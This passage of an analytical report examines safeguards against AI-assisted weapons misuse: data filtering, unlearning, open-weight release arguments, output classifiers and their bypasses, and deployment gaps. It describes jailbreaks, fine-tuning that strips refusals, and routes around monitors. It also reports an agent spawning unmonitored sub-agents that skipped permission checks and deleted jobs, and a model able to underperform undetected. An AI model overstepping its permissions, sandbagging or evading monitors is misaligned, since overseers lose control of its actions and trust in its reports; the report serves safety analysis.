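An experiment at Anthropic had a much smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's score on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction, which is correct for the part of the score above guessing (2.9 of 8.7 points), but two-thirds of that part remained. Scores on general tests did not drop significantly.

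Chen and colleagues compared six ways of flagging documents. A prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate on documents that an AI had written for the purpose. But when they added a prompted classifier as a second check on real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained without filtering. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the AI-written ones. A developer therefore can't infer from a classifier's accuracy that the model will lack the dangerous knowledge, and has to train the model and test it.

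Research from 2026 suggests that filtering training data has a bigger effect on larger models. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford found this in language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, according to Maiwald and colleagues, who found the same in protein language models. These models train on protein sequences instead of words and can predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data.

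As the models grew, their predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins became more accurate. The correlation between predictions and laboratory results rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and by 0.071, or 36% as much, for the filtered ones. On non-viral proteins, the two groups improved equally.

The inability argument depends on how capable the filtered model is, so a widening gap between it and an unfiltered model doesn't strengthen the argument. The filtered protein models still got better at the task as they grew. If language models behave the same way, filtering would delay a model from crossing a threshold but not prevent it. The length of that delay is unknown because nobody has published such an experiment on a language model near the frontier.

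Maiwald and colleagues also restored the lost performance by fine-tuning on the viral proteins they had left out, for under $80 even with the largest model. That model needed at least three times as much computing as the next largest, so cost might become an obstacle for much larger models. Most of the relevant sequences are public, so getting the data would not be an obstacle.

### Removing knowledge after training

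A developer that has already trained its model can use filtering only by retraining from scratch. Unlearning is the cheaper alternative, in which the developer trains the finished model further so that it does badly on the dangerous subject but as well as before on everything else.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, one of the best other defences, which scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. Before any tampering, the two worked about equally well. Circuit breaking also stopped models from using dangerous passages in the prompt, which filtering couldn't do, and the two together worked better than either alone. No defence they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put dangerous passages in the prompt.

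Unlearning was much less durable than filtering. Circuit breaking soon stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology, so a user could undo it by accident. The same fine-tuning didn't change the filtered models' scores. Maiwald and colleagues summarize earlier research on methods applied after training as showing that jailbreaks or a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can restore the knowledge at negligible cost.

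The likely reason is that later training rarely erases what a model has learned. It tends to add a thin layer of new behaviour on top, which more training can remove. This undermines an inability argument because unlearning lowers the measured score but raises the elicitation shortfall by nearly as much, so the margin below the threshold is hardly any wider than before. Anyone who tested the unlearned model without trying to restore the knowledge would overestimate that margin.

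Teaching a model falsehoods didn't work either. O'Brien and colleagues mixed corrupted biology papers into the training data of filtered models and found that this often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. They think the papers may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

### OpenAI's argument for releasing gpt-oss

These results matter most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the developer's monitors. The developer therefore has to argue that the model couldn't do serious harm even after people alter it, or that it adds little to what people can already get elsewhere.

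OpenAI made both arguments in August 2025, when it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach High, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

To answer the first question, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, took the role of an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but couldn't train a model comparable to gpt-oss from scratch. They rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. They then trained one version on biology problems, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 cybersecurity challenges.

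OpenAI had placed o3 below High. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. It was also worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The cybersecurity version barely improved, and without hints it failed every attempt to break into a set of simulated networks. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field.

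This inability argument is stronger than most because OpenAI used its own best training methods, which few attackers could match. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small, their supporting software was simple, and they never tried putting back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The weights also stay in circulation, so the conclusion has to hold against any fine-tuning methods people invent later.

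OpenAI compared gpt-oss with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. On most biology tests, at least one of these models already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. On SecureBio's tests, the fine-tuned version of gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. Since OpenAI hadn't fine-tuned the other companies' models, the real difference was probably smaller.

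The trouble with the second argument is that every developer can use it in turn. If each release beats the best existing open model by 4 points, each developer can truthfully say it has added little, but after ten releases open models have gained 40 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and say developers should also consider the absolute risk.

The study also bears on filtering. OpenAI had removed hazardous biosecurity text from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets. Yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, since a model can learn a subject well from half the usual data. But it means one can infer very little about what a model knows from a developer's statement that it filters its data.

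Outsiders can seldom check such statements. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) lists data filtering as one of five current safeguard practices. But EleutherAI complained in its 2025 blog post on *Deep Ignorance* that none of the developers who reported filtering had described their methods. Stella Biderman, one of the paper's authors, told Fortune (2025) that companies keep quiet about pretraining because of competition and copyright risks.

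### Open-weight models in 2026

By 2026 the argument from inability was much harder to make for the best open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the nonprofit SaferAI on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model refused none of the cybersecurity and biology tasks, and its performance on them was only a few months behind that of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI and Anthropic had by then stopped claiming that their best models couldn't help a novice, so it is hard to see how anyone could confidently claim this of a model so close behind.

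DeepSeek set out its AI risk management policy on 3 December 2026. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company assigns each model to one of three tiers, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A Chinese news report, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), gives the release conditions in more detail.

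| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessments |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further analysis against red lines, strict mitigations and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | As for L2, with a documented safety margin below the red lines |

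DeepSeek tests models intended for open release without the safeguards that protect its hosted service, which is the right condition for an inability argument. Its first tier covers models that add little to existing risk. This tier has the weakness that Wallace and colleagues pointed out, because whenever anyone publishes a stronger open model, it expands to include models that would previously have needed further analysis.

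The third tier looks more like a true inability argument, because the developer has to show a margin below a fixed limit. But DeepSeek only has to record that margin internally, so outsiders may never see the evidence. The company has allowed some outside scrutiny, though. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess its V4-Pro model, and that Concordia published the results in November.

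If a model's remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek may pause its release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). On the evidence so far, removing a capability from a finished model is the least reliable of these options, because anyone who downloads the model can try to restore it.

### Search and reasoning

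Even a perfectly filtered model can look things up. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a dangerous fact is easy to find online, a person could find it without the model, so the model's help would be limited. This is true of single facts, but in the computer-based trial of February 2026, novices with models did far better on VCT than novices with only the internet, so models evidently do more for people than find web pages. The trial used ordinary commercial models. Repeating it with a filtered model and a search engine would show how much of the uplift comes from stored knowledge, but nobody has done this.

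A strong enough model might also work out missing facts from what it does know. *Deep Ignorance*'s first author, O'Brien, has since written that aggressive filtering may work for a time but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve", and worries that companies are treating it as a robust solution. In a small example from the protein study, further training on non-viral proteins alone closed 63% of the gap on viral mutations between the largest filtered model and the unfiltered model, with the unfiltered model measured before any such training.

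How much this matters probably depends on the threshold. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering suits precise scientific facts, which a model learns from a small share of its documents. They note that filtering out toxic text has sometimes made models easier to trick, perhaps because a model needs no special knowledge to be toxic. Specific facts matter a lot for the known weapons that CB-1 covers. But Mythos 5 stayed below CB-2 because it was short of new ideas and had poor strategic judgement, and a developer can't create those weaknesses by deleting documents about a subject.

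Cyberattack skills look even harder to keep out of a model. When gpt-oss failed at cybersecurity tasks, it was usually because it managed its time badly, used tools clumsily or gave up too soon. Developers are working hard to fix these faults because they make a model worse at everything, and filtering hacking manuals out of the training data wouldn't stop the developers from succeeding.

### What defenders lose

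The virology that might help someone make a pathogen also helps others make a vaccine. Chen and colleagues found that when a filter was too aggressive, the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology. The reassuring general scores in *Deep Ignorance* are less informative about this kind of loss because the main comparisons left out virology and medical genomics, which overlapped too much with the dangerous questions. Leaving them out makes sense for measuring unrelated abilities, but a vaccine researcher would want to know how the model performs on those subjects.

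*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes keeping hazardous knowledge and labelling it. During further pretraining, the developer puts a marker before each hazardous sentence so that the model can learn to tell dangerous questions from harmless ones. The paper argues that a model refuses more precisely when it knows more about a subject. This approach may well make a better assistant for biologists, but it abandons inability as a safeguard, so the model's safety depends on its refusals.

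With a hosted model, a developer could filter the training data and let only trusted users connect the model to a database of the removed material. The filtered model's ability to use information supplied in its context would then be an advantage.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes another approach, which the company developed with AE Studio. The model gets a separate group of artificial neurons for each sensitive subject. When it trains on virology, for example, only the virology group changes, and the developer can later delete that group. With four subjects, one training run yields 16 possible versions of the model. In tests on models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group worked about as well as filtering and was about as hard to reverse with a small amount of fine-tuning.

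Only the version without the dangerous knowledge could support an inability argument. The developer would still hold the complete model and offer it to some customers, so it would have to secure the weights and control access. Anthropic has not used the method in any of its products and isn't sure it ever will. It measured success by how well the models predicted text, which is only an indirect measure of what they could help a person do. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

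## Output monitors in controlled tests

When a developer can no longer say its model is incapable of helping with a weapon, it has to argue that its safeguards will keep that help from anyone who would misuse it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, treats this as a different form of safety case, needed once a model has the dangerous capability. This argument has to cover the output monitors, the company's response when someone gets past them, and how hard attackers will try. Its central evidence is often a monitor's measured performance.

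A monitor doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Making a biological weapon takes weeks or months and many questions, so one leaked answer helps an attacker only a little. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards on most of the dangerous questions in a field. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* that novices depend on such a method because they need detailed, reliable answers to nearly all their questions and can't check the answers themselves.

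If a project has ten steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each one, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues, who take the 60% from their most successful tester, use a similar model to argue that an imperfect safeguard can still greatly reduce uplift. But the calculation treats the steps as independent, when a universal jailbreak that works on one question will probably work on the next. It also assumes that the attacker can't fill the gaps from another source.

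### From written rules to live blocking

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers begin as a written list of rules, called a constitution, about what the model may and may not discuss. The rules allow it to explain high-school chemistry, for example, but not to help someone acquire restricted chemicals.

A helpful-only model then writes questions in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers create more examples by translating and rewording these, adding known jailbreak techniques, and having a model invent further attacks. They then train two language models as classifiers on all these examples and a large pool of ordinary harmless text.

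The input classifier reads the user's request. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and, after every token, estimates the chance that the finished answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a cutoff, the system stops the answer. To cover a new threat, the developer edits the rules and generates new training data.

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of this system, whose results are easily confused. To test the prototype against human attackers, they invited 405 people to a bounty programme and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got it to answer ten dangerous questions. About 183 people took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. No report contained more than five answers that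 graders judged to be as detailed as the unguarded model's.

The prototype was not commercially viable, though, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. The researchers then built a more practical version, with rules covering only chemical weapons, and tested it on automatically assembled attacks. With the classifiers, the model refused more than 95% of attacks of kinds left out of training, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

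The people who spent thousands of hours attacking the system were therefore testing a version that was too strict to use, and they never attacked the one with the low refusal rate. Refusals also rose by more than the average on questions about chemistry, so the people who ask them are affected more than others.

On a random sample of the human testers' prompts, a model with no safety training gave a harmful answer about 16% of the time, and a model trained to refuse did so about 14% of the time. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%, so most of the protection came from the classifiers. The 16% is low because many testers had reworded the questions so much that even an unrestricted model's answer was harmless.

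One apparent universal jailbreak was actually a software error that let users see up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. An output monitor can therefore fail even when its classifier detects everything it should, if the software around it acts too slowly.

### The 2026 version

A classifier that reads an answer without the question can miss what the answer means. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers were exploiting this weakness, and replaced the two separate classifiers with one that reads the question and answer together. The new system was harder to beat but took 50% more computation to run, so they looked for ways to avoid using the full classifier on every exchange.

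The final design starts with a probe, a simple calculation on the internal signals that the guarded model produces as it writes. Because the model has already computed those signals, the probe adds almost no computation. If the probe's score passes a cutoff, a separate language model reads and scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block.

The table compares four designs. Cunningham and colleagues counted a vulnerability as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The top row shows their rebuild of the older design, so its refusal rate differs from the 0.38 points above.

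| Design | Added computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

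In a month of trials on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe saved compute by sending only about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier.

The evidence of greater robustness is weaker. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final design over about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate, that many attempts would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The final design is probably more robust than the older one, but this test can't establish that by itself. The attempts also aren't independent, which weakens the comparison further.

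No tester in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions against either two-stage design. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the design with two classifiers, using automated tools and substantial effort. Whether a bounty finds a universal jailbreak therefore depends on who takes part and how long they try.

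Getting past a monitor can also make the model less useful to an attacker. One attack on the older design cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. But the gap between the two results suggests that someone could find an attack that lowers the score even less.

### OpenAI's two-stage monitor

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a two-stage biology monitor. A fast topic filter first decides whether a piece of text concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model places the text in a written classification of biological threats, which determines whether the user may see it. The system checks the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer. Unlike Anthropic's small first-stage models, which look for signs of an attack, OpenAI's topic filter looks only for biology.

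Teran, in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, compares the classification's three main levels to a traffic light. Red covers weapons-related help with no legitimate use, yellow covers detailed laboratory help that could be used to develop either a vaccine or a weapon, and green covers general explanations. OpenAI trained the agent itself to refuse red requests and to give only general answers to yellow ones.

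OpenAI reported recall (the share of relevant material caught) and precision (the share of flagged material that is relevant) for each part of the monitor.

| Part | What it has to find | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic filter | Biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Dangerous biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The company measured the two recall figures on different kinds of text, so their product, 80%, may not be the share of dangerous exchanges that the whole system catches. It tested the topic filter on text resembling normal traffic, and the reasoning monitor on a deliberately hard set that included jailbreaks an earlier version had missed. The reasoning monitor would probably do better on ordinary dangerous requests. The topic filter might do worse against someone trying to hide that a conversation is about biology, because its 96% recall was measured mostly on people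 with no reason to hide it.

Human testers also attacked the system. Sixteen people with relevant doctorates made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. OpenAI says it fixed each of these or decided on review that the content was allowed. The testing group FAR.AI spent 40 hours and found three partial vulnerabilities. The UK's AISI found seven universal attacks over four rounds. AISI had much better information than an outsider would, including the monitor's reasoning and the text of the policy the monitor was applying.

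OpenAI patched the system against all seven attacks, but it published the system card before AISI had tested the updated system. The attacks still show how much test results depend on access, since testers given only the public product might have found none of them.

OpenAI also tested whether the guarded system helped novices answer questions about biological threats. People with scientific training outside biology took two quizzes, one with only a search engine and one with both a search engine and the agent. On one topic, the average score was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On the other, it was 37.8% without the agent and 36.9% with it. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect and found none. The agent could still provide a smaller benefit, and an hour-long quiz doesn't measure what someone might extract from it over several weeks.

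### When almost every user is harmless

The recall and precision figures don't show how a monitor would perform in deployment, where dangerous exchanges are extremely rare. Suppose a company handles 100 million exchanges, of which 10 are dangerous. The first stage of its monitor flags 95% of the dangerous exchanges and 0.1% of the harmless ones. The second stage rereads the flagged exchanges and keeps the flag on 90% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the harmless ones.

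| | Dangerous exchanges | Harmless exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 10 | About 100 million |
| Flagged by the first stage | 9.5 | About 100,000 |
| Still flagged after the second stage | About 8.6 | About 1,000 |

About one in 10,500 flagged exchanges is dangerous after the first stage, compared with about one in 118 after the second. The monitor catches 86% of dangerous exchanges and wrongly flags one harmless exchange in 100,000, yet more than 99% of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. That is tolerable if the consequence is a blocked answer, but if a company banned or reported everyone flagged, nearly all of the people it punished would be innocent. Specialists could review 1,000 exchanges by hand, but not 100,000.

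High precision in a test doesn't carry over to this setting. The reasoning monitor's 64.7% precision comes from a test set with many dangerous examples. In the invented example, a monitor with good recall and few false alarms has a precision of 0.85%, purely because dangerous examples are so rare.

By itself, the second stage would catch 9 of the 10 dangerous exchanges but flag a million harmless ones, and the company would have to run an expensive model on all its traffic. Putting a cheap filter in front solves both problems but lowers recall somewhat, because the second stage doesn't check the dangerous exchanges that the first stage misses, on average 0.5 of the 10. The two stages together can't catch more than the weaker one would alone, and an attacker who gets past the topic filter avoids the reasoning monitor entirely.

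A company also can't check recall in service. With 10 dangerous exchanges in 100 million, it has almost nothing to measure, and it doesn't know about the ones the monitor missed, so it has to rely on examples from testers. If a monitor catches 59 independent test examples in a row, the company can be 95% confident that recall on examples like those is at least 95%. But real attackers may not resemble the testers, and a universal jailbreak would reduce recall to nearly zero for anyone who used it.

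### From attacker effort to a risk estimate

The tester who found the one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's final design needed 30 hours. Whether that is reassuring depends on how much of an obstacle 30 hours of work would be to someone planning an attack. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) show how a developer could quantify this in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*.

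The hypothetical developer has already accepted that its model could help a novice. It asks experts to write a set of dangerous requests that represent a real project, then pays a red team to try to get the safeguarded model to answer them. For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the hours spent. A separate team estimates how long it takes to replace a banned account, and the developer adds that time to the curves. It then combines the curves and extends them to cover longer projects.

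The developer next estimates how likely an attack is to succeed after a given amount of work. Write *u*(*t*) for a novice's chance of success after time *t* with an unguarded model, and *g*(*t*) for the chance with the guarded one. If a novice makes *Q* requests a day, and evading the safeguards for *r* requests takes an extra *E*(*r*) days, then

*g*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *u*(*r*/*Q*)

In other words, the novice makes the same progress but takes longer. Some novices give up before they finish. To get the yearly risk, the developer averages the chance of success over the time that attackers are willing to spend, which has the distribution *f*(*t*), and multiplies by the number of attempts a year, *a*, and the damage from a success, *D*:

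risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *g*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

It does the same calculation for a world without the model, and the difference is the risk that the guarded model adds.

In an invented example, an attacker's project needs 100 requests to a model. At two requests a day, it takes 50 days if the model has no safeguards. Evading safeguards adds another 150 days. Only attackers who finish can succeed, and each of them has a 10% chance. If 40% of attackers would work for 50 days but only 2% would work for 200, the safeguards reduce the chance of success per attempt from 4% to 0.2%. Suppose that the chance would be 0.1% with no model at all, that there are 10 attempts a year, and that each success kills 1,000 people. The safeguards then reduce the expected deaths the model adds each year from 390 to 10.

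If 4% of attackers, rather than 2%, would persist for 200 days, the guarded AI model adds 30 deaths a year, which is three times as many. Nobody has measured that percentage, and nobody can survey the attackers. The developer can measure how long it takes to evade the safeguards, at least for its own testers, but experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the attackers' patience, the damage, and the chance of success with and without the AI model. Patience matters most because the safeguards in this calculation work only by wearing attackers down. Clymer and colleagues call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and say that some of its assumptions are false. A developer can choose cautious values, but if all of them are too cautious, it will raise alarms about AI models that are safe.

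A published universal jailbreak can also cut the extra 150 days of evasion time to almost nothing for everybody, which returns the example to 390 deaths a year. The developer therefore keeps testing after release and promises to fix a failure, or restrict the model, within a month. In a simulation with illustrative numbers, the risk took three months to pass the limit after the safeguards failed, because attackers still had to finish their projects. Anthropic similarly planned to reinforce Opus 4's classifiers within days to weeks of discovering a jailbreak. Slower monitors that check conversations afterwards help it find failures that the live classifiers missed.

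This reasoning suits biological weapons better than cyberattacks. A month's delay is acceptable when an attack takes many months, but Clymer and colleagues leave open how to handle harm that needs only a few requests or happens within days. They also confine the case to novices with less than $30,000. An expert would need fewer answers, could check them, and might be more willing to wait.

The safety case also still relies partly on what the model can't do. One of its main claims is that the model can add serious risk only by helping novices along the single route that the developer studied. Its argument for dismissing rare misbehaviour relies partly on the model being unable to cause large-scale harm by itself. Another assumption is that language models can't fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. These assumptions were reasonable in May 2025 but are harder to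 defend for a model like GPT-6 Astra, which has reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks and can underperform undetected when told to.

As far as the public record shows, no developer has published a safety case this complete for a real model. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that OpenAI and especially Anthropic gave decent evidence that their safeguards against misuse were fairly robust, though not a full and valid safety case, and that Google DeepMind's report contained almost nothing about its own safeguards. Outsiders have begun to measure attacker effort. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by FAR.AI, estimates how much it would cost to find a universal jailbreak for each company's models. FAR.AI broke some defences quickly and cheaply, while others held up. An attacker blocked by one company's monitor can try another company's model, so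 one developer's low risk estimate doesn't describe the risk to the public.

### Layers that fail together

Developers rarely rely on a monitor alone. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes defence in depth, in which developers combine safeguards at several stages so that one failure does limited damage. This helps less if the safeguards fail on the same requests.

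OpenAI reported that ChatGPT agent gave unsafe answers to 12.1% of hard prompts from expert testers, and that its reasoning monitor missed 16.2% of the dangerous content in a separate hard test set. If the test sets were comparable and the failures independent, about 2% of dangerous requests would get past both the model's refusals and the monitor. If the monitor missed every unsafe answer the model gave, it would add no protection and the figure would be 12.1%.

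The model and its monitor may well fail together, because OpenAI used the same classification of threats to train the model and to design the monitor. A gap in the classification would weaken both. OpenAI also reports FAR.AI's warning that the agent's defences relied heavily on monitoring its reasoning and tool use, a "potential single point of failure". FAR.AI still thought it better to monitor the reasoning than the final answer alone, since the reasoning can reveal how the model interprets the user's intent. It also judged the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested.

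Anthropic's research offers some evidence that a developer can choose layers of monitoring with different weaknesses. Cunningham and colleagues found that mistakes were less correlated between their probe and a separate classifier than between two separate classifiers. Pairing a small classifier with the probe stopped more attacks than pairing it with another classifier, even though the probe takes almost no compute to run.

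SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026 show how easily a developer can lose a layer of safeguards without noticing. When SecureBio switched to an early version with the biology classifiers off, the model refused only 2.1% of requests on SecureBio's DNA-screening benchmark, while earlier OpenAI models tested the same way had refused 100%. In some cases the new model replaced the dangerous material with something harmless and kept helping. This lowers the immediate risk, but the user might be able to apply the same help to the original material.

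The production classifiers still blocked every request, so testing only the finished product would not have revealed the change. The classifiers now provided almost all the protection on this task.

Suppose the classifiers stop 99% of such requests. If the model behind them refuses 2.1%, about one request in 100 gets through. If the model independently refuses 98%, about one in 5,000 does. The difference matters most when the classifiers aren't blocking requests, either because an attacker has beaten them or the company has turned them off for a trusted customer. SecureBio mentions both possibilities. Anthropic exempts some vetted organisations from certain classifier blocks, while continuing to monitor how they use the model.

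OpenAI corrected this fault before release, a week after SecureBio's first findings, with a version that refused every request even without the classifiers. But SecureBio measured the improvement on the same benchmark that had revealed the fault, so the perfect score is weaker evidence that the model would refuse other kinds of dangerous request.

A developer can guard against this kind of loss by testing each layer separately as well as the complete system. OpenAI, for example, ran its main jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra without the production classifiers. Such tests sometimes produce low scores, which show how much protection would remain if the classifiers failed, rather than what the public can get from the model.

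Broader tests of refusals also show large differences between models. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark that checks whether a model refuses hazardous biology questions, and SecureBio uses it alongside harmless questions to detect excessive caution. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones, while the best models refused more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. Excessive caution was uncommon in SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, where almost every model answered nearly all the harmless questions and the most restrictive answered 75%.

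The same comparison covered open-weight models, some of which were both capable and permissive. SecureBio concluded that even the best safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if attackers can freely download one of these models instead.

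## Safeguards and misuse observed in deployment

A laboratory test measures how well a monitor works when it is switched on. A safety case also assumes that the monitor is on everywhere people can reach the model, which a developer can check only in deployment. Field evidence is messier than test results because nobody controls who uses a model or what they ask, but it has exposed a failure that thousands of hours of attacks on Anthropic's classifiers had missed.

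### Eleven months without classifiers

In May 2025, Anthropic began releasing models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that until April 2026 these classifiers had not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors chat with models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 people had access to the models without these classifiers and generated about 133 million exchanges.

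The cause was a software flag that was meant for internal use but was carried by contractor traffic. The flag turned off both blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have caught, so no suspicious conversation reached a reviewer. Anthropic still had transcripts, but someone would have had to search them.

Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many had no screening that could stop even the attackers described in CB-1, who have only a basic technical background. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

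After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people sent during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations on subjects with both peaceful and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk.

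The review is reassuring about ordinary contractors but less so about the attacker Anthropic described. Someone who had taken a red-teaming job to get access to the model would have had a perfect excuse for asking dangerous questions, and those conversations would be among the 378. If 34 of the 378 had been concerning, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in 20. Reading the other 348 would have removed most of that doubt.

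Anthropic also relied on most conversations being short. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, gives the reasoning that serious help with a bioweapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. But 133 million exchanges among 50,000 people is an average of 2,660 each, so an attacker could have spread a project over many short conversations. Mowshowitz objects that even one conversation could matter to someone stuck on a single problem. This seems more likely to apply to a skilled team than to a novice, who would get stuck repeatedly.

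Anthropic had published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the gap was still open. It rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low, without considering the feedback platforms as a possible source of risk. In August, it retroactively raised that rating to low. The review had found no harm, so the change reflected the loss of a protection that the February rating had assumed. The size of the change is unclear because, as Mowshowitz points out, "low" and "very low" don't seem to have strict definitions.

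A smaller incident on the same platforms also came to light in April. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

### Why the gap matters for safety cases

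An inability argument would still have held despite this failure, because it doesn't rely on safeguards. Anthropic's argument for releasing Opus 4 and later models depended on the classifiers, so it didn't cover people who could use the models without the classifiers.

Average performance hides this problem. Suppose classifiers run on 99.9% of a company's traffic and stop 95% of the dangerous requests there. If dangerous requests are spread evenly across all traffic, the company still stops 94.9% of them. But an attacker who gets a job on the platform that produces the other 0.1% faces no classifiers.

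Better red-teaming of the classifiers wouldn't have helped. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programmes were attacking a running system, so their results apply only to traffic that goes through it. Mowshowitz writes that if someone told him they had got around the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had avoided them altogether, without needing a jailbreak.

A safeguard argument therefore needs a list of every route to the model, with evidence that the protections work on each one. A developer could test each route regularly by sending harmless messages designed to trigger the classifiers and checking that they are blocked and logged. These tests would probably have exposed the contractor gap quickly, but only if the feedback platforms had been on the list.

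Anthropic said that finding this gap made it more likely that there were others it didn't know about. An incident in the same Risk Report, described by ai.rud.is, gives some support for this. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and none of them were under automated monitoring. Anthropic found out because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. It believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

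Anthropic said it disclosed these failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Rivals may have no such gaps, may not have looked for them, or may have found them without disclosing them.

### The cost of false alarms

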